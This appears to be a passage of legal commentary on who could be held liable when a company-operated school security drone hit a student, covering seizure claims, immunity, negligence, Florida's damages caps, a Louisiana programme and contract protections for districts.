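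The constitutional claim depends on what the pilot meant to do. Ramming the student to stop him is a seizure, even though the pilot had the wrong person. If the drone had been chasing someone else and hit the student by accident, most courts would find no seizure, and the student would have to show that the pilot's conduct "shocks the conscience".

The school would not have qualified immunity as police officers do, because that defence protects individual officials, not school districts. The pilot probably could not use it either, since the company resembles the private prison operator in *Richardson*.

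The student's best claim is probably a negligence claim against the company. Blad reported that the company both makes and flies the drones, so it could not easily blame a separate manufacturer. But Florida protects the state's employees and agents from personal liability for ordinary negligence, and a contractor can count as an agent if the government controls its work closely enough. Using that defence would strengthen the student's argument that the pilot acted for the state.

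A claim against the school district would be worth much less. The version of the statute published by the Florida Senate in 2023 limits payments to $200,000 per person and $300,000 per incident unless the legislature votes for more. Treatment for a serious head injury could cost far more than the per-person limit.

The student might fare worse under Louisiana's new programme. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 521 (SB 488)* (2026) explains that the state education department may choose the company that operates the drones. If the department also wrote the rules for using the drones, he could not sue the department for damages under Section 1983.

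The Florida sheriff's partnership with the company also means his detectives should not lead the investigation. An outside agency should secure the video and flight logs in Austin as soon as possible.

The school district can protect future victims through its contract with the company. The Florida Attorney General has quoted a state law that lets public bodies require private contractors to indemnify or insure them. The district could also require the company to give up any claim to the state's immunity and to carry enough insurance to pay injured students directly.
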